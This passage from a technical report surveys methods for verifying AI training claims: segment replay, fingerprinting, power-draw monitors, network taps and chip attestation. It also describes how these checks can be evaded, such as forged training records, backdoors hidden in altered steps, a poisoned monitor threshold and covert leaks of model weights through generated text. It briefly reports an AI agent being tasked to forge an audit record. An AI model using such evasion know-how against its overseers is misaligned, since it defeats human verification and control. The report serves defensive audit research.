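The segments must also form one continuous run. Otherwise, a trainer could commit to genuine segments from one run and deliver a model from another. The auditor can check that the code at the end of each segment matches the code at the start of the next, as at a handover between providers, and that the last code matches the delivered model.

### How many segments to draw

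Suppose a share s of the segments is false and the auditor draws k of them. Each draw has a 1 − s chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that all k do is (1 − s)^k. The chance of drawing at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 1% of segments are false, the chance that 300 draws include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95.1%. The table gives the smallest number of draws that reaches each target.

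| False share of segments | Draws for 95% | Draws for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The length of the run does not appear in the formula, so 300 draws work as well for a million segments as for 10,000. The true chance is slightly higher than the formula gives because the auditor would not draw the same segment twice. For ten draws from 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate exact chances of 5%, 22.8% and 40.9% when one, five or ten steps are false. The formula gives 4.9%, 22.4% and 40.1%.

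The work required for 300 draws depends on the length of a segment. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 1,000 segments, so the auditor would have to replay 30% of the run. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the auditor would have to replay only 3%, but the trainer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints.

Long segments make scattered cheating easier to catch. If 1% of steps were false and spread at random, about 63% of 100-step segments would contain at least one false step. A trainer who knows this will put all the false steps together so that fewer segments contain any.

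Replaying a random sample of segments will usually miss a single altered step. If the run has 10,000 segments, replaying 300 of them has a 3% chance of finding the altered step, and a 95% chance would require replaying 95% of the run. Replaying the other segments won't reveal the change, because every later step follows correctly from the altered weights.

Missing one invented step in 100,000 hardly matters for the compute claim, since inventing it saves almost no compute. If a trainer invented 5% of the segments to inflate the total, checking 59 random segments would give a 95% chance of catching them. But sampling is not a reliable way to rule out a backdoor (a hidden behaviour planted in the model), because a few pieces of data can be enough to plant one. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to replay individual steps until together they have covered the whole run.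 To make this possible, they have published all the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, which few commercial trainers would do.

### From the largest updates to random draws

The method goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it for settling who had trained a stolen model and for checking work done by untrusted machines. The trainer records the settings, the weights at intervals, which items went into each batch, and a hash of those items. The verifier replays some of the segments and accepts them if the weights at the end of each are close enough to the recorded ones.

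Their experiments show why the segments have to be short. They retrained a small image classifier from the same starting weights with the same batches, and measured how far the result was from the original as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. The difference was about 0.1% after one step and about 96% after the whole run. A tolerance wide enough to accept an honest repeat of the whole run would therefore accept almost any other model too.

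Jia and colleagues also use a statistical test to check whether the run's starting weights look random. Without this check, a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps, and claim to have begun with lucky random weights. The weights of one of their models failed the test after about seven steps of training on average. Shavit proposes a stricter rule, in which the trainer generates the starting weights from a short seed with a known program, so that the verifier can confirm they are random.

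To save work, the Proof-of-Learning verifier replays only the segments where the weights change most, on the theory that a false record would contain suspiciously large jumps. But a trainer can work out from its own record which segments will be replayed. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers later found ways to make false records pass with less computation than honest training.

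The timing of the commitments and of the random draw solves part of this problem. A trainer that must submit commitments throughout the run can't wait until it has a finished model and then invent a history that leads to it. If the segments to be checked are drawn at random after the record is final, the trainer also can't concentrate its honest work on them.

Neither measure helps if a false segment can pass the replay. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Such code would give the same result every time, so the auditor has to read the code as well as run it. They also point out that limiting a trainer's undeclared computing would reduce how much it could use to forge a record.

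The trainer's logs may still help to choose segments, as long as some draws remain random. Xia and colleagues rank the steps by how unusual their reported losses and weight changes are, then take some draws from the most unusual group and the rest from the whole run. They calculated how many draws each method would need for a 90% chance of selecting a false step, and timed audits of that size. For two kinds of false learning rate, the guided method took 49% and 67% less time than purely random draws. For skipped updates that did not look unusual, it took 38% more time. They set the number of draws using the locations of the false steps, which a real auditor wouldn't know, so a real audit might not save as much time.

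### Tests on small models

SciCheck is the most direct test of the sampling formula. Nguyen and colleagues trained 2,700 models of three types, each with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some runs were honest. In others, the trainer reversed the signs of some gradients, trained on corrupted data, or stopped early and invented the rest of the record. The auditor replayed ten segments of 50 steps and compared the run's gradient statistics with those of its own reference run.

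SciCheck achieved F1 scores of 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 on the three types of model, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of false runs the system rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct. SciCheck rejected no honest runs for two of the model types and 4.4% of honest runs for the third, an image classifier whose calculations did not repeat exactly.

Re-running a sample caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, because those attacks affected every segment. It missed only runs that were partly invented. When 10% of the run was invented, between 31% and 47% of the false runs passed, compared with the formula's prediction of up to 35%. When 30% was invented, 2% to 4% passed, compared with a predicted 3%. One run passed even though the auditor drew a partly false segment. Its trainer had stopped training 35 steps into the segment, and the tolerance for that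 model was loose enough to accept the result.

The gradient statistics barely distinguished invented runs from honest ones, because the trainer had copied the statistics from its own genuine training. The replays alone did as well as the full system on two types of model and slightly better on the third. Checking a run required between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly for the auditor's reference run. The replays took less than 1.5 seconds. For a large model, an auditor would do better to skip the reference run and calibrate the tolerance on a few short segments.

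SciCheck's auditor and trainer used the same kind of hardware. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which their chips differ. After replaying a segment, the auditor computes one gradient from its own final weights and another from the trainer's, using the same batch, and compares the two gradients value by value. A single overall distance could miss a change confined to a few weights, so the auditor checks whether the small, typical and large differences are all within limits. These limits were set beforehand using honest replays on ten types of chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

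When the limits were set using the first 100 steps, at most 0.43% of later honestly computed steps failed the check. When Su and colleagues tripled the limits and reused them with different data or settings, at most 1.1% of honestly computed segments failed. The check caught every segment in which the trainer had dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used a less precise number format or altered the data.

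OVIG was also tested against an attacker who knew its limits and tried to change particular answers of a 4-billion-weight language model without exceeding them. With no check, 86% of the attempts succeeded. None succeeded under OVIG's limits, even with segments of 2,000 steps. At that segment length, a check on the overall distance between weights, like the one in Proof-of-Learning, let every attempt through.

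For a run of a million steps, replaying 5% of the segments adds an estimated 14.3% to the computing. That looks low, since five auditors each replay the sample, which should add about 25% if a replayed step takes as long as a training step. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB, but these figures are for a trainer adjusting only about 25 million of the model's weights. The design also assumes that most of the auditors are honest, and it does not keep the data private.

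A 5% sample has only a 5% chance of finding a single false segment, so OVIG relies partly on a financial penalty. The trainer pays a deposit and loses it, along with its fee, if any sampled segment fails. If cheating saves $100,000 and has a 5% chance of being caught, the fee and deposit together have to exceed $2 million for cheating to lose money on average. This could deter a trainer who wants to save on computing, but probably not a government or someone planting a backdoor.

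### When a replay does not match

If each sampled segment has a 0.4% chance of failing, an honest trainer has a 70% chance of at least one failure in 300 segments. Hardware faults raise this chance further. Google's checks on Gemini 2.5 caught about one corrupted step in every 6,700. If another trainer's checks missed corrupted steps at that same rate, 300 segments of ten steps would have about a 36% chance of including at least one. OVIG's rule that a trainer forfeits its fee after a single failure would therefore be harsh for a large run. The auditor should first repeat the failed segment on other chips, and then find where the two calculations differ.

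Arun and colleagues designed Verde's dispute procedure to do this when two providers run the same job from the same start and get different results. A referee with little computing power decides between them. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps:

1. Each provider sends codes for 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The codes match up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
2. Both providers re-run those 400 steps and send a code for every twentieth step. The codes now match up to step 5,060 and differ at step 5,080.
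3. Both re-run those 20 steps and send a code for each one. The first difference is at step 5,067.
4. For that step, both send codes for the inputs and outputs of every operation, in order. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
5. If the providers performed different operations, the referee checks which one the agreed program specifies. If their inputs differ, the referee traces the inputs back to the checkpoint, the data or an earlier operation. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats that one operation.

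In this example, each provider re-runs 420 steps, or about 5% of the job. The referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model would take. The outcome is reliable only if at least one provider is honest.

Verde at least doubles the computing, because two providers do the whole job. It also needs honest results to match exactly, so it uses the RepOps library. *TAO* allows small differences and looks for the first operation whose results differ by more than its tolerance. The referee then checks that operation against the theoretical limits on rounding error, or a committee votes if those limits are too loose. Cryptographic proofs would make a second provider unnecessary, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the job itself.

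Nobody is likely to train one of the largest models twice to settle possible disputes, but the trainer and auditor could use the same search on a single failed segment. The search works well for a software difference, which will recur. An intermittent hardware fault probably won't recur, so the trainer's second attempt will match the auditor's result instead of its own committed checkpoint. The trainer then needs fingerprints from the original run to show where the fault occurred. The size of the difference can also help distinguish a fault from an invented segment. In the SciCheck tests, the weights in an invented segment never changed, so the replay differed from the committed result by the full amount that the weights should have changed. A brief fault in a short segment would usually cause a much smaller difference.

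### Replaying a very large run

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one checkpoint is about 4.9 TB at 12 bytes per weight. If the trainer divided the run into 10,000 segments, replaying 300 of them would take 3% of the run's 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 925,000. That would occupy the original 16,384 chips for about 2.4 days. Shavit argues that trainers would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one, and 3% is close to the lower figure.

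Storage is harder, because 10,000 checkpoints would need nearly 49,000 TB. SciCheck reduces this by having the auditor draw segments during the run. The trainer commits to a batch of checkpoints, the auditor draws from it, and the trainer deletes the rest. In its tests, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. If the auditor drew once a day from a run the length of Llama's, the trainer would hold about 620 TB of that day's checkpoints, plus up to 2,900 TB for the 300 drawn segments if it kept them all until the end.

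If segments are drawn during the run and the total number of draws is fixed, the trainer can cheat after the last draw, knowing that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability, so that the trainer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

Some distributed runs are much easier to sample. In a DiLoCo run, an auditor can replay the stretch of work one replica does between exchanges without replaying the other replicas. The updates that reached Covenant-72B's model came from roughly 93,000 such stretches, each typically 20 minutes on eight chips. Replaying 300 of them would take about 800 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the computing behind those updates. The auditor would also have to recompute how some rounds combined the updates, which takes little computation. If the replicas do not wait for one another,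 the auditor also needs the event log.

Exact replays so far have used much smaller models than Llama 3.1 405B. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, but trained only small add-ons to them. Donaghy and colleagues can replay any step of OPEN-1B's original training on a single ordinary computer, but the model is about 250 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. An auditor of a very large run should therefore plan to use the original type of chip and the original software, and first check on a few segments that honest replays match before relying on the method. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the data during the run, so the trainer can't commit to all of it in advance and has to commit to each batch as it appears.

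The biggest obstacle is probably secrecy, because the auditor needs the code, the weights and some of the data. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the trainer publishes only hashes of its data and reveals a batch when the auditor selects it for checking. If the run goes through the data once, a 3% sample of the steps reveals about 3% of the data. The sample reveals much more if the run makes many passes, with the data in a different order each time. For example, replaying 1% of the steps in each of 200 passes would expose about 87% of the data.

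Shavit proposes running the replays on a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, where the trainer loads the secret files and the auditor learns only whether the files passed. Secure hardware might eventually serve the same purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure that rival states would all trust "a tall order", and says most ways of verifying such agreements will probably need years of research first.

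A commissioned audit needs less. The auditor could rent chips from one of the original providers, using an account the trainer doesn't control, and replay the segments there under a confidentiality agreement. The trainer would still have to trust the auditor with its code and weights, so it should agree to this access before the run starts. If the trainer refuses access only after seeing which segments the auditor has drawn, it should fail the audit, because otherwise it could refuse whenever the draw included a false segment.

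## Checking that the delivered model came from the run

Even if every replayed segment passes, the origin claim can still be false, because the trainer may have delivered a different model.

### Matching the file to the last checkpoint

The simplest test is to check whether the delivered file's hash matches the trainer's commitment to the last checkpoint. The full checkpoint includes the optimizer state, which clients rarely receive, so the trainer should also commit to the weights separately.

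The commitment should also cover the other files that affect the model's answers, such as its configuration and tokenizer. OpenSSF, a group that works on open-source software security, has published a format for this, in which the model's publisher lists a hash of every file and signs the list.

*AcroMELD* (2026), which describes a model that recovers fillable forms from PDFs, includes a small example of a good completion record. The record contains the hash of the chosen checkpoint and ties it to the data, settings and code. The software can create the record but not overwrite it. This makes a later swap visible, but it doesn't show that the experiment was correct.

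*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a longer chain of records that covers training, the converted weights, the server that runs them and the evaluation results. But it links two of its training stages by checking that the second loaded from the file path where the first saved. The path would still match if someone had replaced the file in between, so an auditor should ask for hashes too.

### Changes after the last checkpoint

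Trainers often change a model between the last checkpoint and delivery. The auditor needs codes from before and after each change and enough information to repeat the change, as with a checkpoint converted at a handover between providers. The trainer has to record these when making the change, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

| Change | What the trainer should record | What the auditor does |
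|---|---|---|
| Conversion to fewer bits per weight | Software version and settings, the format of each table of weights, any calibration file, the processor type | Repeats the conversion and compares codes |
| Merging with other models | Codes for all the models, the method and the proportions | Repeats the merge and compares codes |
| Later fine-tuning | The starting code, data, order, settings and new checkpoints | Replays some or all of it |

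Quantization, or converting a model to fewer bits, makes it smaller and cheaper to run. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 popular collections of converted models on Hugging Face. None came with a full record of the conversion software's build settings.

They then tried to reproduce eight converted files whose publisher had disclosed more than most publishers do. Only one file matched when they worked from the published description alone. They got seven to match on one type of processor after adding two missing details: the number format of each table of weights and a compiler setting that affects rounding. The eighth, made with older software, never matched.

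Some conversions also use a calibration file, which stores estimates of how much each weight matters, made by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. The trainer therefore has to save the original calibration file, not just the sample text.

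A signature on the converted file shows who published it but not which weights it came from. It is also unsafe to accept any file that is close to the expected one. Liu and Tsai made tiny changes to a converted model so that it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and they could not distinguish these changes from ordinary rounding differences with their statistical checks.

Conversion programs can also have bugs. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a test that Amazon uses to find them. Engineers load a released model, train it for one step with a learning rate of 0, and export it. The weights should not change, so the exported file should match the original bit for bit. Across all its checks, Plumbline found 61 problems in three training frameworks, and 32 of them gave no warning.

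If the trainer has lost the conversion record, the auditor can still compare the two models' weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared samples of weights from a 4-bit model and its full-precision parent. Their similarity was 0.998, versus 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. This is good evidence of descent, but at 4 bits the method can't distinguish rounding from light fine-tuning.

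An auditor can also use the same samples to detect a merge, because a merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the auditor needs the right list of possible parents, because the calculation will also produce proportions for a wrong list.

### Fingerprinting every update

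A matching final code is only as good as the record that leads up to it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a way to check that record without storing thousands of checkpoints. Software on the trainer's machines builds a signed record, the witness, as the run proceeds:

1. Before training, the software records hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer state and the program that performs an update. It also measures the program's size, because a large enough program could contain hidden training data.
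2. Before each update, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
3. After the update, it fingerprints the new weights and optimizer state. These fingerprints must match the ones at the start of the next update.
4. It draws a random number that depends on what it has just recorded, and uses it to decide whether to replay the update. In the tests, it replayed about 1% of updates.
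5. In a replay, it repeats the update from the saved state and compares the results. It also records one randomly chosen weight from each version.
6. For the final checkpoint, it records a hash of the complete weights, which the auditor can compare with the delivered model.

To fingerprint the weights quickly, the software multiplies each table of weights by a much narrower table of fixed random numbers and hashes the result. Suppose a row of weights is (4, 1, 2) and the fixed numbers are (1, 2, 3):

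4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12

Changing any single weight changes the total. To keep the total at 12, a cheat has to change at least two weights, for example by adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. With 100 columns of fixed numbers, a cheat has to change at least 101 weights in the row to keep every total the same, so the random check of single weights is more likely to find a changed one.

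This guarantee is weak in the worst case. If a cheat alters 101 weights in one row of a 2-billion-weight model, a random check of one weight at 1% of updates has about a 5 in 10 billion chance of finding the change at any given update. But when Liu and Sharma tried to change a model's behaviour while preserving its fingerprint, the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

The witness also stores codes for short, overlapping stretches of the training text. To find out whether the trainer used a particular passage, the auditor computes the passage's codes and searches for them among the stored ones. This can show that a passage was present or absent, but only in that exact wording, so the search would miss a paraphrased test question.

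Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the smallest, they swapped, added or removed training sequences. The system caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model by the standards of earlier research. They spread these attacks evenly over the run, so the replays had many chances to catch them. A single altered update would usually go undetected, as it would in a spot-check.

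At 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The same 19% overhead on Llama 3.1 405B would add about 5.9 million chip-hours, over six times as much as the 300 replayed segments in the earlier example, but the trainer would avoid storing all those checkpoints. The 2-billion-weight test used only two chips, so the overhead on thousands is hard to predict. The published tests also don't cover DiLoCo, where each replica would presumably need its own chain of records.

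### Whether the trainer could alter the witness program

In the theoretical version of the system, a cryptographic proof shows that the witness program ran correctly. Such proofs are slow, so the practical version uses a program whose code is deliberately hard to read. This program runs on the trainer's machines and holds the secret keys that sign the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate it, copy its code or change it without invalidating the record.

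Everything else depends on this assumption. A trainer that extracted the keys could sign a record of updates and successful replays that never happened. The program also shares a running Python process with the trainer's code, which might interfere with it. The software checks for this, but Liu and Sharma call the protection "best-effort".

Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent running the Kimi K3 model eight hours to forge a valid record, and it failed. They did not have a professional security audit done. One failed attempt by one agent is weak evidence that a company with skilled engineers and months to prepare would also fail. The practical version seems good enough for their public research leaderboard, but a regulator should also replay some segments on machines that the trainer doesn't control.

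The witness does not vouch for the starting weights either, so the auditor still has to regenerate them from their seed, as Shavit proposes.

### Testing what a model has just seen

An older method needs no protected program, only the trainer's checkpoints and data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, noticed that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it as

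memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training passage

Suppose the loss on unseen text stays at 3.20. Passages from the twelfth segment might have an average loss of 3.20 before the model trains on them, 3.10 just after, and 3.15 a few checkpoints later. Their memorization goes from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.05. If the trainer invented the twelfth checkpoint, the peak of 0.10 would be missing.

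The effect appeared in a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model and in the Pythia models, where it was clearer at 1 billion weights than at 70 million. Checking 1% of the data in every segment added about 1.3% to the original training compute.

The method could also expose a switch between runs. When Choi and colleagues joined the first half of one GPT-2 run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no lasting memorization of the data used before it. An attacker could hide the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, but the invented checkpoints failed the memorization test.

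To detect omitted data, they measured how much memorization rose for each passage. Suppose 10% of unseen passages fall below some low level of increase, but only 2% of passages used in training do. If the trainer secretly left out half a segment, about 6% of its passages would fall below that level:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

Dividing 6% by 10% gives 60%, an upper estimate of the share of data left out. In tests on GPT-2, this measure separated honest segments from those with as little as 5% of the data missing. Because the measure gives only an upper estimate, an auditor should use it to choose segments for replay, not to accuse the trainer.

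Undeclared additions are much harder to find. Liu and Sharma fairly criticise the method for rarely detecting them, a weakness Choi and colleagues had already acknowledged. A model can memorize all the declared data normally and still train on something else, and the memorization test failed to detect even 50% more data in a segment. Large additions did produce unusually large changes in the weights, which a verifier could then investigate by replaying the training, but a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

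### Re-running the evaluations

If the trainer claims particular test scores, the auditor should re-run the tests on the file that matches the commitment, because an online service that carries the model's name may be running a different version. Proving which model answered a query is a separate problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a model family's name is not enough to identify what produced a result. The auditor needs the exact checkpoint, number format, server software, prompts and scoring rules. The Training Witnesses leaderboard can record a test's inputs and outputs but does not check the scoring.

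A model may do well because it trained on the test questions, so the auditor should add new ones. The model's score on these may differ slightly from the trainer's reported score by chance. On 1,000 new questions of equal difficulty, a model that gets 80% right on average would score between about 77.5% and 82.5% in 95% of tests. If the trainer reported 80%, a score of 70% would therefore be a reason to doubt the claim, while 79% would not.

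### Checking whether the loss is plausible

The final loss should also fit the model's declared size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual formula, which comes from research on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the predicted loss, and E is the part that no amount of training removes. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third as the number of training tokens D grows. Researchers estimate the other constants from smaller runs.

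Suppose E is 1.70, the size term is 0.08, the data term is 0.16 and β is 0.28. The predicted loss is 1.94. If the trainer used only half the declared tokens, the data term would rise to 0.16 × 2^0.28, or about 0.194, and the loss to about 1.974. **Leaving out half the data would raise the loss by less than 2%**, so detecting the omission requires a very accurate formula.

Predicting how well a model should perform given its claimed compute requires comparable runs with the same kind of data, tokenizer and training method. The checklist in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) includes how the researchers counted parameters, data and compute, and whether they repeated any data. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that predictions of a model's test scores became reliable only when the largest run used to make them had at least about 1/300 to 1/100 of the target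 model's compute. For a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, that means a comparison run of roughly 1.3 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which few auditors could afford to do themselves.

Better training methods can also reach the same loss with less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports matching the loss of four leading open models with 15 to 127 times less compute. An auditor who inferred Magic's compute from an ordinary scaling law could overestimate it by a factor of 100. A good loss therefore doesn't show that the trainer used the declared compute, though a loss far worse than predicted is a good reason to ask questions.

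### Why good scores say little about compute

High test scores are even weaker evidence, because a trainer can get much of a model's ability from elsewhere, for example by distilling another model. Microsoft AI (2026) argues against relying on distillation, but acknowledges that it is a faster way to acquire capabilities. A trainer could produce a strong model by distillation with little compute, then claim to have used far more on original training.

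Another way to fake a run is to start from someone else's finished weights, which comparing weights can often reveal. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test, with no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models began from independent random weights. The tests found every related pair among 21 open models, and they worked even after long fine-tuning.

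Such comparisons still need careful interpretation. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. Outsiders could learn little from the number until they could compare it with the usual range for unrelated models, about 0.3 to 0.7. An auditor should publish that range alongside any correlation it reports.

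Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because the new model copies the teacher's answers, not its weights. The auditor instead has to check samples of the committed training data for text written by another model, and the trainer's accounts for large purchases of model outputs.

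## Evidence that does not depend on the trainer's records

Most of the checks so far start from the trainer's own records, such as logs, checkpoints or lists of data. An auditor who suspects that the trainer invented those records needs evidence from another source. The providers' traffic and energy records help, but they show only how much data moved and how much power the machines drew. Electrical measurements on the chips, devices that fingerprint network traffic, reports signed by the chips, and cryptographic proofs could show more. The first two require equipment installed before the run starts.

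### Electrical measurement

The current a chip draws varies in a pattern that depends on its workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an auditor could use this pattern to detect hidden training. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran a small language model or trained one.

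To set up the monitor, the auditor needs no examples of hidden training, only recordings of the work that the trainer has declared:

1. The auditor records the chip doing each kind of declared work. In this test, that meant reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Software divides the recordings into five-second windows and learns their usual pattern.
2. The auditor makes a second set of recordings of declared work and sets a threshold that only 5% of their windows exceed.
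3. During monitoring, the software scores how far each new window departs from the usual pattern. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained undeclared training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, so the data can't rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour on a busy chip. Even at one per 8.8 hours, 16,384 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,860 false alarms an hour.

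The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. Kimpson found that when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed one of the hidden runs completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the auditor would have had no warning. An honest mistake can also cause missed detections. The monitor missed all 188 episodes when the first set of recordings covered only text generation and the second also included idle time.

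The auditor should therefore watch the chip while making the recordings, then run some known training to confirm that the monitor flags it. This training has to resemble the kind that a trainer might hide. With the raised threshold, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed a test that used only ordinary training.

An alarm means only that the chip did something outside its declaration. The monitor also reacted to work that had nothing to do with AI, and to training that discarded every update. The method can therefore help detect undeclared computing, but it can't show whether a run finished or which model it produced. In a training audit, it would be most useful for checking chips that the trainer reserved but says it left idle. It would probably be much worse at detecting that a second model was being trained on chips meant for the first, because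 the two workloads would look alike.

The auditor must trust its own probe, the reference recordings, and whoever guards the probe at each provider's site. The results come from one chip and a model with 168 million weights. Signals can also change over time, and a reference made from a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a complete inspection system built around such taps. Both designs are for agreements between rival states,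 so they assume that each side may have sabotaged its own chips to cheat the other.

The system would work as follows:

1. As data enters or leaves, the auditor's device hashes it in small groups of packets. The device sends only these codes to the auditor, and the trainer keeps the original data.
2. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the trainer a copy of everything sent to the auditor. The trainer recomputes the codes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
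3. The trainer's equipment forwards the codes on its own schedule, so that the auditor's device can't hide a message in their timing. Another splitter lets the auditor confirm that the trainer's equipment hasn't changed them.
4. Later, the auditor picks some codes at random. The trainer must load the matching data into an isolated facility inside the data centre.
5. At least three sets of computers in the facility, one trusted by the trainer, one by the auditor and one by a third party, check the data against the codes. They then replay the computation that supposedly produced it. If they agree, they release a short result and nothing else.

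Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Even the fast chips that perform the replay can be untrustworthy. A small, simple device gives them the inputs but not the answer that the trainer claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that answer to fake a match.

The trainer fails the check if it can't produce the data for a code or if the data doesn't match the code. If the replay gives a different result, the cause may be a lie or a technical fault. Cankaya recognises that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every bug as cheating, but leaves the parties to work out how to tell bugs from cheating. This is a large gap for a run on thousands of chips, where technical faults are routine.

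Taps suit inference (using a finished model) better than training. The important data in inference is prompts and replies, which enter and leave a group of machines at modest speeds, whereas in training it is mostly gradients and checkpoints, which move over much faster links inside the data centre. To check training, the auditor would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit, or tap the internal links and probably examine only random samples of their traffic.

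A run on several clouds is easier to verify in one respect, because the data exchanged between sites has to leave the buildings. In a DiLoCo run, a network tap at each provider could fingerprint every update that a site sends. The auditor could then replay the work between two exchanges and check the result against the fingerprint recorded when the update left the site. This would be stronger evidence than the providers' meter readings. Combined with replay, the taps could support the completion and compute claims, and also the origin claim if they captured the final checkpoint.

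The arrangement is more complicated when the trainer rents its computing hardware, because the provider controls the building and would have to allow the taps, while the trainer holds the original data. If the trainer encrypts its traffic, the taps will hash the encrypted version, so the trainer also has to keep the keys.

A tap at the edge of a data centre doesn't prevent undeclared computing inside it. Instead, Cankaya and colleagues try to stop the results from leaving unnoticed. Their device overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that both sides help to generate. The largest remaining leak is in the text that models produce. If replay has to tolerate small differences between honest results, they estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips serving users at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second:

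200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 megabits per second

That is enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Exact replay would close most of this gap.

Nobody has yet built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their device in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and other researchers have already built the packet-cleaning part for 100-gigabit links. Nobody has built the isolated facility either, and engineers still have to find out whether simple splitters work reliably on the fastest internal links. The system also needs guards and inspections to ensure that no other cable or radio link bypasses the taps.

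### Attestation and protected hardware

Some processors and AI chips can sign a report about their own state, called an attestation. It typically contains:

- the chip's identity and model;
- its firmware version and security settings;
- hashes of the software it has loaded;
- a random number that the auditor has just supplied, which shows that the report is new;
- a signature from a secret key inside the chip, with a certificate from the manufacturer.

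The auditor compares the hashes with those of a program it has already examined. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this comparison can prove that nobody has tampered with the code running on the chip.

An attestation identifies the software a chip loaded but doesn't show that the chip's arithmetic was correct. The chip hashes the program when it loads and doesn't check the calculations afterwards, so a chip with a silent fault could issue the same report as a working one. If the program contained a bug like BLOOM's, the report would correctly identify the program without revealing the bug. Nor would the report show which data the program used or how many steps it completed, unless the program recorded these and added their hashes to the signed report.

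Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves the auditor's trust to the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware. Song also notes that attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so an auditor of a run on several clouds might get reports for only part of the run.

Flaws in the firmware of protected hardware can undermine its reports, and secrets can leak through side effects such as timing. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the protection NVIDIA declares for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Such attacks are a concern because the provider houses the chips and may have close ties to the trainer.

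Many processors also have a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A trainer could in principle run the whole job there, but it is usually too small for a large model and too slow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a small image model this way took about 31 times as long as usual.

Their own system, AFTUNE, uses protected hardware only for replays. It lets a client check a fine-tuning job without seeing the model's weights:

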